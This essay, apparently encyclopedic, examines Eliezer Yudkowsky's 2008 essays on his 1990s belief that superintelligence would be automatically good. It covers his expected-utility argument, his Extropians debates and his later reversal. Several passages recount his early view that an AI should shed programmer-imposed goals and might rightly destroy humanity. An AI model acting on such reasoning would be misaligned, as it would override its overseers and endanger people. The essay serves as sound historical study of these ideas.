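# Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of why he once believed superintelligence would be automatically good

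## The 2008 essays and what is needed to read them

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence, best known for warning that machines much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. In the second half of the 1990s he believed instead that any sufficiently intelligent machine would find out what is right and do it, so the best thing a person could do was help build one soon. How people built it hardly mattered to him. In September and October 2008 he published twelve autobiographical essays, most of them about that belief and how he lost it. In one, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he described his old aim as "a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible". A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He had wanted researchers to try every approach that looked workable, preferably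 all at once, in an effort like the wartime project that built the atom bomb.

Yudkowsky later took nearly the opposite position. He wrote that "AIs are not automatically nice" in a list of theses that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted and answered on his blog. Caplan agreed with that thesis. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a post known as "Death with Dignity". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay from the same year, summarizes the post's view as "we're all virtually certain to die soon".

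Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and never attended college. Scientific American, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, called him "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" and found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing. He has spent most of his working life at a nonprofit that began in 2000 around his work and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was first called the Singularity Institute, after the 1990s word for the upheaval that he and others expected once machines smarter than people began improving themselves.

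### From blog posts to a book

The essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that Yudkowsky then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He posted there most days. The autobiographical pieces came after a long run of posts on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. He chose that order on purpose. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he explains that he held the story back because he "wanted it to be clear that Eliezer1997 had gotten it wrong". (Eliezer1997 is the author as he was in 1997; an Eliezer1996, an Eliezer2001 and several others also turn up.)

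This makes the essays hard to follow for anyone who starts with them. Yudkowsky names a couple of flaws in his old argument, then tells readers who have been following along that they can count the rest themselves. The story also relies on the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the future into a small region of the possible outcomes, whether or not it resembles a mind. He had written a separate post about optimization on September 13, two days before the first of the twelve essays.

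Nine of the essays tell the story. The dates come from the September and October 2008 archive of GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors Yudkowsky's posts.

- *My Childhood Death Spiral* (September 15): how he came to overrate intelligence as a boy, and to assume that more of it meant more morality.
- *My Best and Worst Mistake* (September 16): why he refused to define "intelligence", and what he studied as a result.
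- *Raised in Technophilia* (September 17): his childhood faith in technology and the first crack in it.
- *A Prodigy of Refutation* (September 18): how his skill at beating other people's ideas persuaded him that his own were correct.
- *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (September 19): his argument that creating a superintelligence must be right.
- *That Tiny Note of Discord* (September 23): the small objection that first set him thinking about how to give an AI a morality.
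- *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (September 24): how he kept his plans while the reasons for them changed.
- *My Naturalistic Awakening* (September 25): the new view of intelligence that finished the old belief off.
- *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (September 30): what he decided once he saw what his early designs would have done.

The other three stand beside it.

- *The Level Above Mine* (September 26): he measures himself against the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes and the mathematician John Conway, and comes off worse.
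- *Beyond the Reach of God* (October 4): a thought experiment about a universe in which nobody steps in to prevent the worst, with the moral that nothing forbids human extinction.
- *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (October 5): how he came to treat probability theory as a law of reasoning. It rejoins the story near the end, where he throws out his old theories.

Two posts from the same days, "Competent Elites" and "Above-Average AI Scientists", stayed out of the set.

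The essays later moved, with the rest of Yudkowsky's posts, to LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Overcoming Bias in 2009. In 2015 MIRI published an edited selection of the posts as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The twelve essays became its Part X, "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", and *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), a guide for group readers of the ebook, lists them as pages 1535 to 1601. LessWrong's 2017 edition of *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* has the same twelve, after an introduction by Rob Bensinger. The book describes this part as "a last in-depth illustration of the dynamics of irrational belief". So it presents the story as a case study in how a person fools himself, and Yudkowsky picks his episodes for what they teach about reasoning. Someone who wants the history of an idea about AI has to allow for that purpose when reading them.

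The wording differs between the blog and book editions. In the blog text of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he was afraid to slow his momentum "into the Singularity"; the book replaces "the Singularity" with "the intelligence explosion". In the book, he also promises in 2001 that "MIRI will start coding" as soon as it has the money, although the institute did not yet have that name. The website Read the Sequences carries the book's text, while GreaterWrong keeps the readers' comments, including some from people who had known him at the time.

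A bigger problem is that he wrote from memory. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he says, "Don't ask me to read my old writings; that's too much pain". In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he remembers the important events but is "not really sure what order they happened in, let alone what year". He therefore claims less precision than a label like Eliezer1997 implies. The messages he wrote at the time are better evidence of what he believed in a given year, though the essays are the better source for where he thinks he went wrong.

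### Moral realism, moral internalism and expected utility

Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist says that if torturing children for fun is wrong, it is wrong even in a society where everybody approves of it, much as the earth would still circle the sun if everybody denied it. Realism alone does not settle how to discover such truths or whether knowing them would change what anyone does.

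On that last point, moral internalism holds that anyone who judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. Suppose a man says he ought to give money to charity but feels no pull at all to give. An internalist concludes that he doesn't really believe he ought to. An externalist can accept that he does, because externalists think judgment and motive are separate things that usually go together in people because most people also want to be good. Internalists can still allow for a good deal of bad behaviour, since the pull may be too weak to overcome laziness. The young Yudkowsky needed the much stronger claim that the pull wins every time, in every possible mind, including minds built nothing like a human one.

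Expected utility comes from decision theory. To find the expected utility of an act, take each outcome it might have, multiply the value of that outcome (its utility) by its probability, and add up the results:

EU(act) = p₁ × U₁ + p₂ × U₂ + …

Utilities serve only to compare options, and the zero on the scale has no special meaning. An even chance of an outcome with utility 10 or one with utility 0 has an expected utility of 5, so it is better than a certain outcome with utility 4. Adding 100 to every utility makes the comparison 105 against 104, and multiplying every utility by three makes it 15 against 12, so the gamble is still better. In 1997 Yudkowsky treated "life has no meaning" as the case in which every outcome has a utility of zero, and built an argument on it. By 2008 he recognized that he had mistaken utility for "an absolute level of inherent value", which is not part of the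 mathematics.

### Three claims inside the early belief

To call a superintelligence automatically good is to make at least three claims, and each could be false while the others were true:

1. Knowledge: a superintelligence would know what is right.
2. Motivation: it would be moved to do what is right.
3. Benefit: what is right would be good for the human beings alive at the time.

A machine might know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. It could write a faultless treatise on ethics while tearing down cities for building material. A machine with both the knowledge and the motivation might still harm people. In the 1990s Yudkowsky thought pleasure was one of the best candidates for something desirable in itself. If pleasure were the only such thing, a machine that always did right might take human bodies apart and use the matter to make something that could feel more pleasure.

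Yudkowsky asserted the first two claims outright. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls believing that any superintelligence would "automatically do what was 'right'" and would understand what was right better than people could. He did not claim to know what morality ultimately was, and meant to leave that question to the superintelligence.

He also ran the two together, by way of a definition. He thought of "should", he writes in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, as a "purely abstract essence of compellingness", so that any mind which worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. On that definition no separate question about motive can come up. If some mind could follow a moral argument to the end and shrug, then the argument was not a correct moral argument in the first place. In 2008 he identified this as the flaw: he had equated "right" with a universally compelling argument,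 one that would move every possible mind, and had never given a reason for the equation. He had not shown that such arguments exist. Nor had he shown that people mean anything of the kind when they call an act right. (He did consider that there might be no right answer for a machine to find, and believed he could prove that this possibility made no difference to what one should do.)

Yudkowsky was prepared to give up the claim that superintelligence would benefit humanity. As he reconstructs his 1997 reasoning, anyone who predicted that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was claiming either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right. He added that he saw no reason to believe the first, but he did not rule it out, and his view implied that if it were true, the machine should wipe out humanity.

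That is a reconstruction, and he says he does not trust it. A message from September 1998, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, is firmer evidence. He sent it to the Extropians list, an email list for transhumanists (people who want to use technology to get past the limits of human biology). He writes that he is now "willing to accept" that the only reward for his work will be a painful death for himself, for those he loves and "for the entire human race". The "Powers", meaning superintelligences, might erase humanity for "simple efficiency", even if people were no threat to them. In the same passage he accepts that life may be meaningless, so it isn't clear whether he thought this extinction would serve a higher purpose. Either way, he did not think the belief guaranteed human survival.

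The young Yudkowsky was confident that machines would do right, and he hoped that this would include keeping people alive, but he did not expect them to be kind. This helps explain his later alarm. He had already considered that a superintelligence might kill everyone for a good reason, but in 2002 he realized that his own design would have done it "pointlessly".

The three claims are easy to confuse. The list that Caplan answered included "AIs are not automatically nice," "moral internalism is false," and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Caplan accepted the first, found the others too full of jargon to judge, and wrongly assumed that all of them were roughly synonymous. Moral internalism is the view that moral knowledge and motivation are linked. Even if it is true, AIs could fail to be nice if morality turned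 out to demand something terrible for people. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds can exist, and a moral realist can accept it by holding that some very clever minds would know the moral truth and not care.

### Timeline, 1996 to 2008

Where no dated document establishes the year, the dates here are the ones Yudkowsky remembers. At least one reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered most of the change it describes happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky remembered.

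- 1996: Yudkowsky meets the idea of the Singularity and decides at once to spend his life bringing it about.
- 1997: He argues that building a superintelligence is the right thing to do if anything is.
- 1997 or 1998: He notices that molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, could wipe out humanity. He concludes that AI has to come first.
- 1998 and 1999: He defends the early belief on the Extropians list, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom is one of his opponents.
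- 2000: The Singularity Institute starts up with money from Brian Atkins. Yudkowsky begins to ask what morality an AI should have in case his belief is wrong.
- 2001: He publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design an AI to be benevolent. "Friendly AI" is his name for such a machine.
- 2002: He puts a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* online, a paper that breaks general intelligence down into five layers, from code up to deliberation. Late in the year he gives up the early belief.
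- 2004: In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he revises his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at.
- 2006: Overcoming Bias begins.
- 2008: He spends much of the summer posting on metaethics, and publishes the twelve essays between September 15 and October 5.

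## 1995 to 1997: how the belief formed and the argument built on it

Yudkowsky traces the early belief to quarrels with his parents. When he questioned Judaism as a boy, he writes in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, they told him that logic has limits and that he would see the truth of the religion once he had more experience. They said much the same whenever he thought they were doing something unwise, telling him that maturity and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. However bright he was, he could do nothing about his lack of experience. He argued about religion once at home and once at school, got nowhere, and stopped.

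He concluded that people who play down intelligence don't understand it. As far as he could see, his own intelligence had shaped everything about his life, and even the virtues people contrasted with intelligence seemed to depend on it. Self-knowledge, for instance, required enough intelligence to learn some evolutionary psychology. He didn't see the flaw in his version of the quarrel until his twenties, when he realized that a boy of eleven could not have been more intelligent than his parents. At that age he had scored 1410 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. But in *The ways of child prodigies* (2005), a mailing-list message, he warned readers not to picture a high-school graduate with the same score, since he had known more than such a graduate in some ways and less in others. By 2008 he thought his parents would have won any fair contest, and that their mistake was to use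 their intelligence against itself.

As a teenager, Yudkowsky regarded intelligence as the most unfairly distributed advantage, ahead of wealth and health, and he intended to make sure everyone got more of it, himself included. He did not want to rule over anybody. "The strong exist to serve the weak," he wrote at the time. In a comment under the original post of *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he told a reader that intelligence had been "a terminal value" to his younger self, meaning something he valued for its own sake.

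### The affective death spiral

The essay's title refers to what Yudkowsky calls an affective death spiral. It starts from the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality of a thing raise one's opinion of everything else about it. LessWrong's *affective death spiral* entry defines the spiral as a halo effect in a feedback loop, where each nice thing a person says about an idea leads, on average, to more than one further nice thing. If ten compliments prompt fifteen more, those fifteen prompt about twenty-two, and the admiration keeps growing without any new evidence. The enthusiasm dies out if the first ten prompt only five. In a 2007 post, now on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky described a believer who uses the great idea to interpret an event, takes the interpretation as further confirmation, enjoys the feeling, and looks for another event to interpret.

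In his own case, the idea was intelligence. He says, for example, that this was how he became certain that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence. He had no physics to support that belief, which was just one more good thing to believe about a very powerful mind.

He also came to believe that a superintelligence would be moral, and for this he had a reason of sorts. Someone asked him how he knew it would be, since being a good person depends on wisdom and has nothing to do with intelligence. His parents used to tell him nearly the same thing, and he put the objection down to denial. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking, and he said that anyone who doubted the connection could try explaining the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In that puzzle, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet if both betray they end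 up worse off than if both had cooperated.) He concluded that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality".

The chimpanzee example shows that a creature needs some intelligence to reason about ethics, but not that more intelligence always makes it behave better towards others. In 2008 a commenter called TGGP made this point by imagining a cow reaching Yudkowsky's conclusion "as a bolt plunged into its brain". Yudkowsky replied that remarks like this had led his younger self to expect only bad analogies from his critics. Another reader, JimmyH, defended the analogy, arguing that people are much smarter than cows and use their intelligence to get things that no cow wants.

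Yudkowsky had also grown up suspicious of anyone who talked about risk. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. *Raised in Technophilia* recalls that at nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions that the earth would soon run out of resources. Yudkowsky came to see history as a long fight between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination and anesthesia. He especially disliked people who claimed the middle ground by saying that technology has risks as well as benefits. He thought they wanted either applause or an excuse to regulate, and backing away from full-speed progress felt to him like joining them.

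He still defended part of this in 2008, citing an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000. But he thought he had been wrong to assume that avoiding his opponents' mistakes would make him right.

### *Staring into the Singularity*

In 1996 Yudkowsky borrowed *True Names* from a library. In it, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that human history would reach a point beyond which nobody could extrapolate. Vinge (1993) had already made the case in *Technological Singularity*, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and attributed it to the creation of entities more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky recalled two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, that his first thought on reading *True Names* was that Vinge was right,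 and his second was that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

A few months later he published a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, which he announced to the Extropians list on November 18, 1996. According to his announcement, the essay tries to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". It also offers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which is to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He called it interim because he did not claim to know the real meaning, and he thought people should work on making something smarter than a human that could find it out. His 1997 argument was a longer version of this one.

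Ten days after the announcement he wrote to a man whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology, and sent the list a copy. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* he compressed the forecast into six lines. Computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research themselves, each doubling still takes eighteen months of their time, but their time then runs twice as fast. The doublings therefore take 18 calendar months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, so computing power "goes to infinity" three years after computers match human researchers. To find the starting point he put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes nearly 17 doublings, or about 25 years. With the final three years added, he dated the Singularity to "approximately 2025".

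In the same letter, he told his correspondent that these arguments were "actually totally implausible". He thought the forecast was too optimistic because bacteria in a dish also double, yet don't outweigh the world after four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. He went on revising the essay. The opening that Papworth quoted on her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005) uses a doubling time of two years and arrives at 2021. The next line reads, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

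Yudkowsky wrote much less about the ethics of superintelligence than about its timing. In December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", list members accused him of treating the Singularity as a religion. His first long reply, sent on December 2, sorted problems by whether people had to solve them before the Singularity. Artificial intelligence and the nature of consciousness had to be solved before it. Whether the Singularity was a good thing, and whether the Powers (his word for superintelligences) would be ethical, could wait until afterwards. He wrote that people needed only the briefest of answers to those two questions for now, and he gave "Almost certainly" and "of course".

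The same message doesn't quite fit the story he told in 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia* he remembers that AI was his plan from the beginning, and that he first noticed a threat to the survival of life in 1997 or 1998, while arguing about nanotechnology. But in December 1996 he ranked four lines of work by priority and put AI last. He put enhancing human intelligence first, because he did not believe that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI. He also wrote, in explaining the ranking, that nanotechnology "will turn the Earth into gray goo", meaning a mass of tiny self-copying machines that have consumed everything else. He may have written this without thinking about what it meant, but he certainly knew of the danger earlier than he remembered.

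### Why the Powers would be ethical

Yudkowsky stated the early belief most plainly on November 22, 1996, in *Re: Survival ethic (U-Prime)*: "The Powers will be ethical." He thought these superintelligences would deduce the meaning of life and build their motives around it. He distinguished such ethics from morality, by which he meant the drives that evolution had put into people, such as self-righteousness and racism. A superintelligence would erase these drives as soon as it saw how absurd they were. It would not even need the urge to survive, since nothing could threaten it. Superintelligences would never quarrel with each other, because the correct side of any argument would be obvious to all of them. If human life had any true meaning, they would know it instantly and would "upload (and upgrade) us", copying human minds into computers and improving them.

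Someone on the list asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer. To the person asking, the meaning of a chicken's life was to be dinner. Yudkowsky answered on December 3, in another message to the "Singularity-worship" thread. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A mind acts on goals, and most goals serve further goals. A man crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow his nose, and wants to blow his nose to stop an itch.
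2. In people the chain ends with goals that come from evolution or upbringing. Evolution made the itch unpleasant but never justified it.
3. The "Meaning of Life" would be a goal that justifies itself and needs no other goal behind it, much as a First Cause would need no earlier cause.
4. Such a goal could not depend on who was considering it, just as a First Cause could not depend on anything else.
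5. Any mind that questions all its goals will form the idea of a self-justifying goal. Until it finds one, it can adopt the interim goal of looking.
6. If the goal it finds can override the goals it started with, the mind will be ethical.

These steps do not show that a self-justifying goal exists. A chain of reasons may end at something that has no further reason, whether in a machine or in a man with an itchy nose. The reply to the chicken example is no stronger. Yudkowsky allowed that the meaning of life might be an experience such as pleasure. He said its justification would still apply to everyone, much as an explanation of consciousness must apply to all minds, but the questioner had asked him to prove that it would.

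He knew that the sixth step was only a conditional. A day earlier, in his second message of December 2, he had admitted that he "can't disprove" the idea of Powers not bound by ethics. He wrote that whether a Power obeyed the ethical system it worked out would depend on how far it could redesign itself and on how its "pleasure centers" fitted into the rest of its mind. He thought any Power smart enough to threaten humanity would obey, but called this "just my professional opinion".

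In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled defining "should" as whatever compels a mind, and said he had not even noticed the assumption. But in December 1996 he had noticed that a mind might know what it should do and still not do it, and he had treated this as a matter of how the mind is built. Perhaps he lost sight of the possibility as his theory hardened over the next year, or he may have held both views without comparing them.

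He already feared that safeguards could do harm. He thought the Powers would be ethical if their discoveries could override their built-in goals, so he advised against giving them anything like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which "could wind up backfiring in a major, major way". On the last day of 1996, in *Re: Goal-based AI*, he replied to a critic who had quoted his recipe for AIs, "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose", and objected that he had never adequately explained the difference between ethics and emotion. Yudkowsky answered that he had explained it many times and that repeating himself would not help. Another list member, Hara Ra (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, found that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the discussion into theology.

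His confidence about human survival was also limited from early on. He told the list on December 3 that the Powers "won't knock us off", but added that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, ethically speaking he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. By September 1998 he no longer expected the happy outcome. He described his earlier vision, in which he survived and became a Power, as "suspiciously malleable to my own desires".

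### A high standard for opponents

In *A Prodigy of Refutation* Yudkowsky blames part of his overconfidence on his talent for refuting other people's arguments. The second message of December 2 is an example. A reader had called him arrogant for telling the list that he might not be right, but that anyone he called wrong was almost certainly wrong. He defended the remark with Sturgeon's Law, the saying that 90 percent of everything is crap. By that rule, his own idea had a 10 percent chance of being right before anyone examined it, and his opponent's had a 90 percent chance of being wrong. He added that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, so a single flaw destroys it.

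Both points are fair, and both apply to Yudkowsky's own theory. By Sturgeon's Law, it too had a 90 percent chance of being wrong. Its weakest link was the step from knowing what is right to doing it, which he based on his professional opinion later in the same message. He writes in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that if he had judged his own position as he judged other people's, he would have found the logical gap and rejected the position, "if I'd wanted to".

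He also had a policy of not defining his terms. *My Best and Worst Mistake* describes a kind of bait-and-switch that AI researchers kept repeating. They would define intelligence as something like logical reasoning, write a crude program that proved theorems, and announce that they had built intelligence. He had no academic career to advance and wanted a mind that could actually do things, such as take stars apart for raw material, so he refused to define intelligence for fear of chasing the wrong definition. He had also watched projects fail because they kept to neat mathematics that worked only on toy problems, and he decided that no simple formula could describe real intelligence.

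Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his 1996 self would have been reluctant to put any definition on intelligence at all. That slightly overstates his reluctance, because his message of December 3, 1996 gave what he called a "technical definition" of smartness, taken from *Staring into the Singularity*. It measures smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He went on to describe a leap in which everything a mind could once only comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything it could once only invent becomes obvious. The definition contains no mathematics, so his account of what he avoided is roughly right. It also makes no reference to what a mind wants. A mind could rank highest on all four measures and have any goals at all, which he might have noticed if he had tried to derive the ethics of the Powers from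 the definition.

The refusal did him some good. Since he expected intelligence to be a big puzzle with many pieces, he read widely in cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy and evolutionary biology, and did not rush to build his first bright idea. The harm came in 1997, when he drew a very firm conclusion about intelligence and meaning without having defined either. He writes that people could usefully discuss fire as "that orangey-bright thing" before they knew about atoms, but that they had no business drawing firm conclusions from such a description.

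### The argument for building a superintelligence

By then he no longer wanted to rely on the intuition that a superintelligence would be moral. He set out to show that creating one was the right thing to do whatever the truth about morality turned out to be. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* contains the argument as he remembered it eleven years later. He starts by admitting that he does not know whether life has any meaning. Then he reasons in three moves:

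1. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero. That possibility makes no difference to any choice, so people can always act as if life has a meaning, without knowing what it is.
2. Human beings are still arguing about what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for them. A superintelligence could solve it.
3. People should therefore build a superintelligence.

In the notation of expected utility, let p be the probability that life has meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. Let B be the value of building a superintelligence if that is so, and W the value of waiting. If nothing matters, both acts score zero. Then:

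EU(build) = p × B + (1 − p) × 0

EU(wait) = p × W + (1 − p) × 0

EU(build) − EU(wait) = p × (B − W)

The probability p cannot be negative. If it is above zero, the difference has the same sign as B − W, and changing p changes only the size of the difference. Suppose B is 10 and W is 4. Building comes out ahead by 5.4 if p is 0.9, and by 0.006 if p is 0.001. If p is exactly zero, the two acts tie and nobody has grounds to object to either.

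So the argument's first step is valid. A person who thinks life is very probably meaningless, but isn't certain, should choose exactly as he would if he were sure it had meaning.

But it doesn't settle whether building is better than waiting. If the two numbers are swapped, so that B is 4 and W is 10, the same algebra shows that nobody should build a superintelligence, however unlikely it is that life has meaning. The argument favors building only if B is greater than W, which Yudkowsky assumed because he believed a superintelligence would discover what matters and then act on it. That early belief is therefore a premise of the argument, so the argument can't support it.

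Yudkowsky later applied the cancellation to cases it does not cover. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he goes through several uncertainties: whether life has meaning, whether human life in particular has meaning, and whether the Powers will upgrade people or let them die. He then writes that his dedication to the Singularity is "fairly unaffected" as these probabilities vary between 0 and 90 percent. That is correct for the meaning of life in general, but the chance that everyone dies does not cancel, because it affects how good building is compared with waiting. He addressed that chance with a separate argument, that humanity was bound to die out some day and might as well do so while giving birth to something greater.

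He also argued against waiting until people understood more, because each year of delay would mean deaths that a superintelligence could prevent. By his account, nanotechnology gave him another reason to hurry in 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts were saying that defense against molecular weapons would be easy, perhaps with walls made of a diamond-like material. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb and that attack had been easier than defense since 1945. He writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that realizing people might not survive nanotechnology should have led him to recheck everything he had concluded while ignoring such dangers. Instead, he kept his plan and concluded that people had to develop AI first, at full speed.

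### The case the argument left out

The argument assumes that either some meaning holds for every mind or nothing matters at all. But it is also possible that people have real values, which give them real reasons to act, and that other minds have no reason to share those values. A parent has every reason to want his children to live, even if no proof of this would motivate a machine.

By 1999, Yudkowsky had turned the argument into a design for an AI's starting goals, which he called the Interim Goal System. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, posted to the Extropians list, Dan Fabulich (1999) objected that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" do not exhaust the options, because a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else. He imagined an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. If value is relative to the agent, the AI can be correct that this result is good while Fabulich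 is correct that it is bad, and he would be right not to support building such an AI. Fabulich wrote that this possibility, unlike the claim that nothing matters, "doesn't drop out of the equation".

The numbers below are made up to show how much can depend on it. They score how good or bad the result of building would be, judged by the values of the people who have to decide. Waiting scores zero in every row.

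| What is true about value | Probability | Utility of building | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a universal morality, and the AI follows it | 0.2 | +100 | +20 |
| Humans have real values that do not bind the AI | 0.7 | −100 | −70 |
| Nothing matters | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three together | 1.0 | | −50 |

Without the middle row, building has an expected utility of +20 and looks better than waiting. (Scaling the two remaining probabilities to add to 1 gives about +67.) Including the middle row lowers the expected utility to −50, which makes waiting better. The bottom row adds nothing in either case, as Yudkowsky said.

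The result depends on the figure of −100, which assumes that an AI without human values would be a disaster. If it did only mild damage, say −20, the middle row would contribute −14 and the total would be +6, which would favor building the AI. The example also puts gains under one theory of value and losses under another on a single scale, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. The 1997 argument still fails despite these difficulties, because anyone using it has to estimate how likely the middle case is and how bad it would be, and Yudkowsky had argued as if neither estimate were needed.

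He also argued that anyone who predicted human extinction must think either that extinction was right or that nothing was right. He left out the same possibility here, since a critic could easily have thought that extinction would be wrong and that the machine would cause it anyway.

In 2008 he named two confusions behind this reasoning. One was thinking of utility as "a sort of stuff" that outcomes contain. This did not affect the algebra. He notes that the cancellation works equally well if every outcome has a utility of 100, because the same amount appears on both sides and is subtracted out. The confusion probably misled him earlier, when he listed the possibilities, though he does not make this connection himself. If value is a substance, an outcome either contains some or doesn't, just as a rock either contains gold or doesn't, and it makes little sense to say that the gold is there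 for one person and not for another.

His other confusion was to equate "right" with whatever compels any mind, so he had no reason to assign a probability to a machine knowing its action was wrong and doing it anyway.

### The three "hard problems"

Yudkowsky knew one standard objection to the project. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone do not seem to imply what anyone ought to do. An "ought" follows only from another "ought", so no mind, however powerful, could derive one from pure logic.

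He answered with a comparison. Causes come only from other causes, and real things only from other real things, so by the same reasoning nothing could ever have begun to exist. Since things plainly do exist, there must be something wrong with this style of argument. He therefore grouped three "hard problems" together:

- Consciousness: how can experience arise from computation, when it seems that it can't?
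- Existence: how does anything come to exist where there was nothing?
- Morality: how can anyone arrive at a first "ought"?

His messages from 1996 support his memory on this point. He was already comparing the meaning of life to a First Cause that December, and suggesting that it might be an experience such as pleasure.

An argument that would also prove that nothing exists can't by itself prove that there are no moral truths, so the comparison did block one argument against them. But Yudkowsky still had no argument for an "ought" that binds every possible mind. People know that things exist because they encounter them constantly, whereas the existence of such an "ought" was exactly what his opponents doubted.

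He thought the three problems were connected. If pleasure was what made things desirable, then understanding morality might require understanding consciousness first. Philosophers had worked on such questions for 2,500 years without success. He didn't believe the answers could be complicated, so he decided they must lie outside the range of concepts a human brain can form. He also thought no computation could produce consciousness, so he supposed the brain must use some undiscovered physics. He believed this physics probably involved quantum mechanics, and possibly small loops in time of the kind that general relativity seems to allow. He concluded that only a superintelligence could solve these problems, which gave him one more reason to build one.

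This fits badly with the rest of his plan. If computation can't produce experience, a superintelligence that runs as a program on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. If pleasure turned out to be what matters, the machine would have to learn about it from creatures that could feel it. He does not address this when he recalls the argument. In any case, the failure of human philosophers is evidence only that the questions are hard, not that they have the sort of answer he expected or that a machine that found the answer would care about it.

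By 2015 he was using Hume's objection himself, against people who expected an intelligent machine to be good. In his contribution that year to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, he imagines researchers who train an AI by showing it smiling people, labeled as valuable. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method appears to work. Once it is clever enough to invent nanotechnology, it covers everything within reach with molecular smiley faces. He writes that, because of Hume's law, "raw cognitive power does not intrinsically prevent this outcome".

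## 1998 and 1999: the debate with Nick Bostrom on the Extropians mailing list

In September 1998 Yudkowsky moved from arguing that people should build a superintelligence to describing how to program one. He did so during a debate that Robin Hanson organized about Vinge's prediction. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and that 13 did. Anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians list for two weeks from September 6. On September 7 Yudkowsky used the list to announce *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), a 210-kilobyte manual that he described as about half finished. An hour later he announced *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a shorter text of conclusions drawn from the manual.

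The manual describes a "seed AI", a program that rewrites its own code to become more intelligent. It gets its goals from what Yudkowsky called an Interim Goal System, starting with no fixed final goal and acting on guesses until it learns what is right. The programmers must follow a "Prime Directive" not to interfere: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that this was no excuse for throwing in "all the coercions we want". (He used "coercion" to mean a goal or rule that programmers impose without a reason the AI could work out for itself.) Another list member suggested a single rule of rational self-interest, but Yudkowsky wanted no basic rules, "not even to serve the truth".

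In *Singularity Analysis* he took back part of what he had said in 1996. He wrote that when he told the list the Powers would be ethical, he had not realized that he had no idea what "ethical" meant, or that the ultimate good could require turning all of humanity into spare atoms. He now thought human survival depended on whether superintelligences needed atoms for anything and whether they valued people. If they needed atoms and did not value people, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and said the arguments changed from month to month.

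He was much surer that no goal programmed by a human would last. He treated moral questions as questions of truth, and wrote that "truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies." He argued that an AI that keeps redesigning itself would have many chances to notice that a goal has no justification, and that once the goal faded, it wouldn't come back. He gave an 85 percent chance that at some level of intelligence the logical goals become certain to win. He called it "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence would keep the goals people gave it, and warned readers not to try for that outcome.

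### December 4, 1998: whether to wait a year

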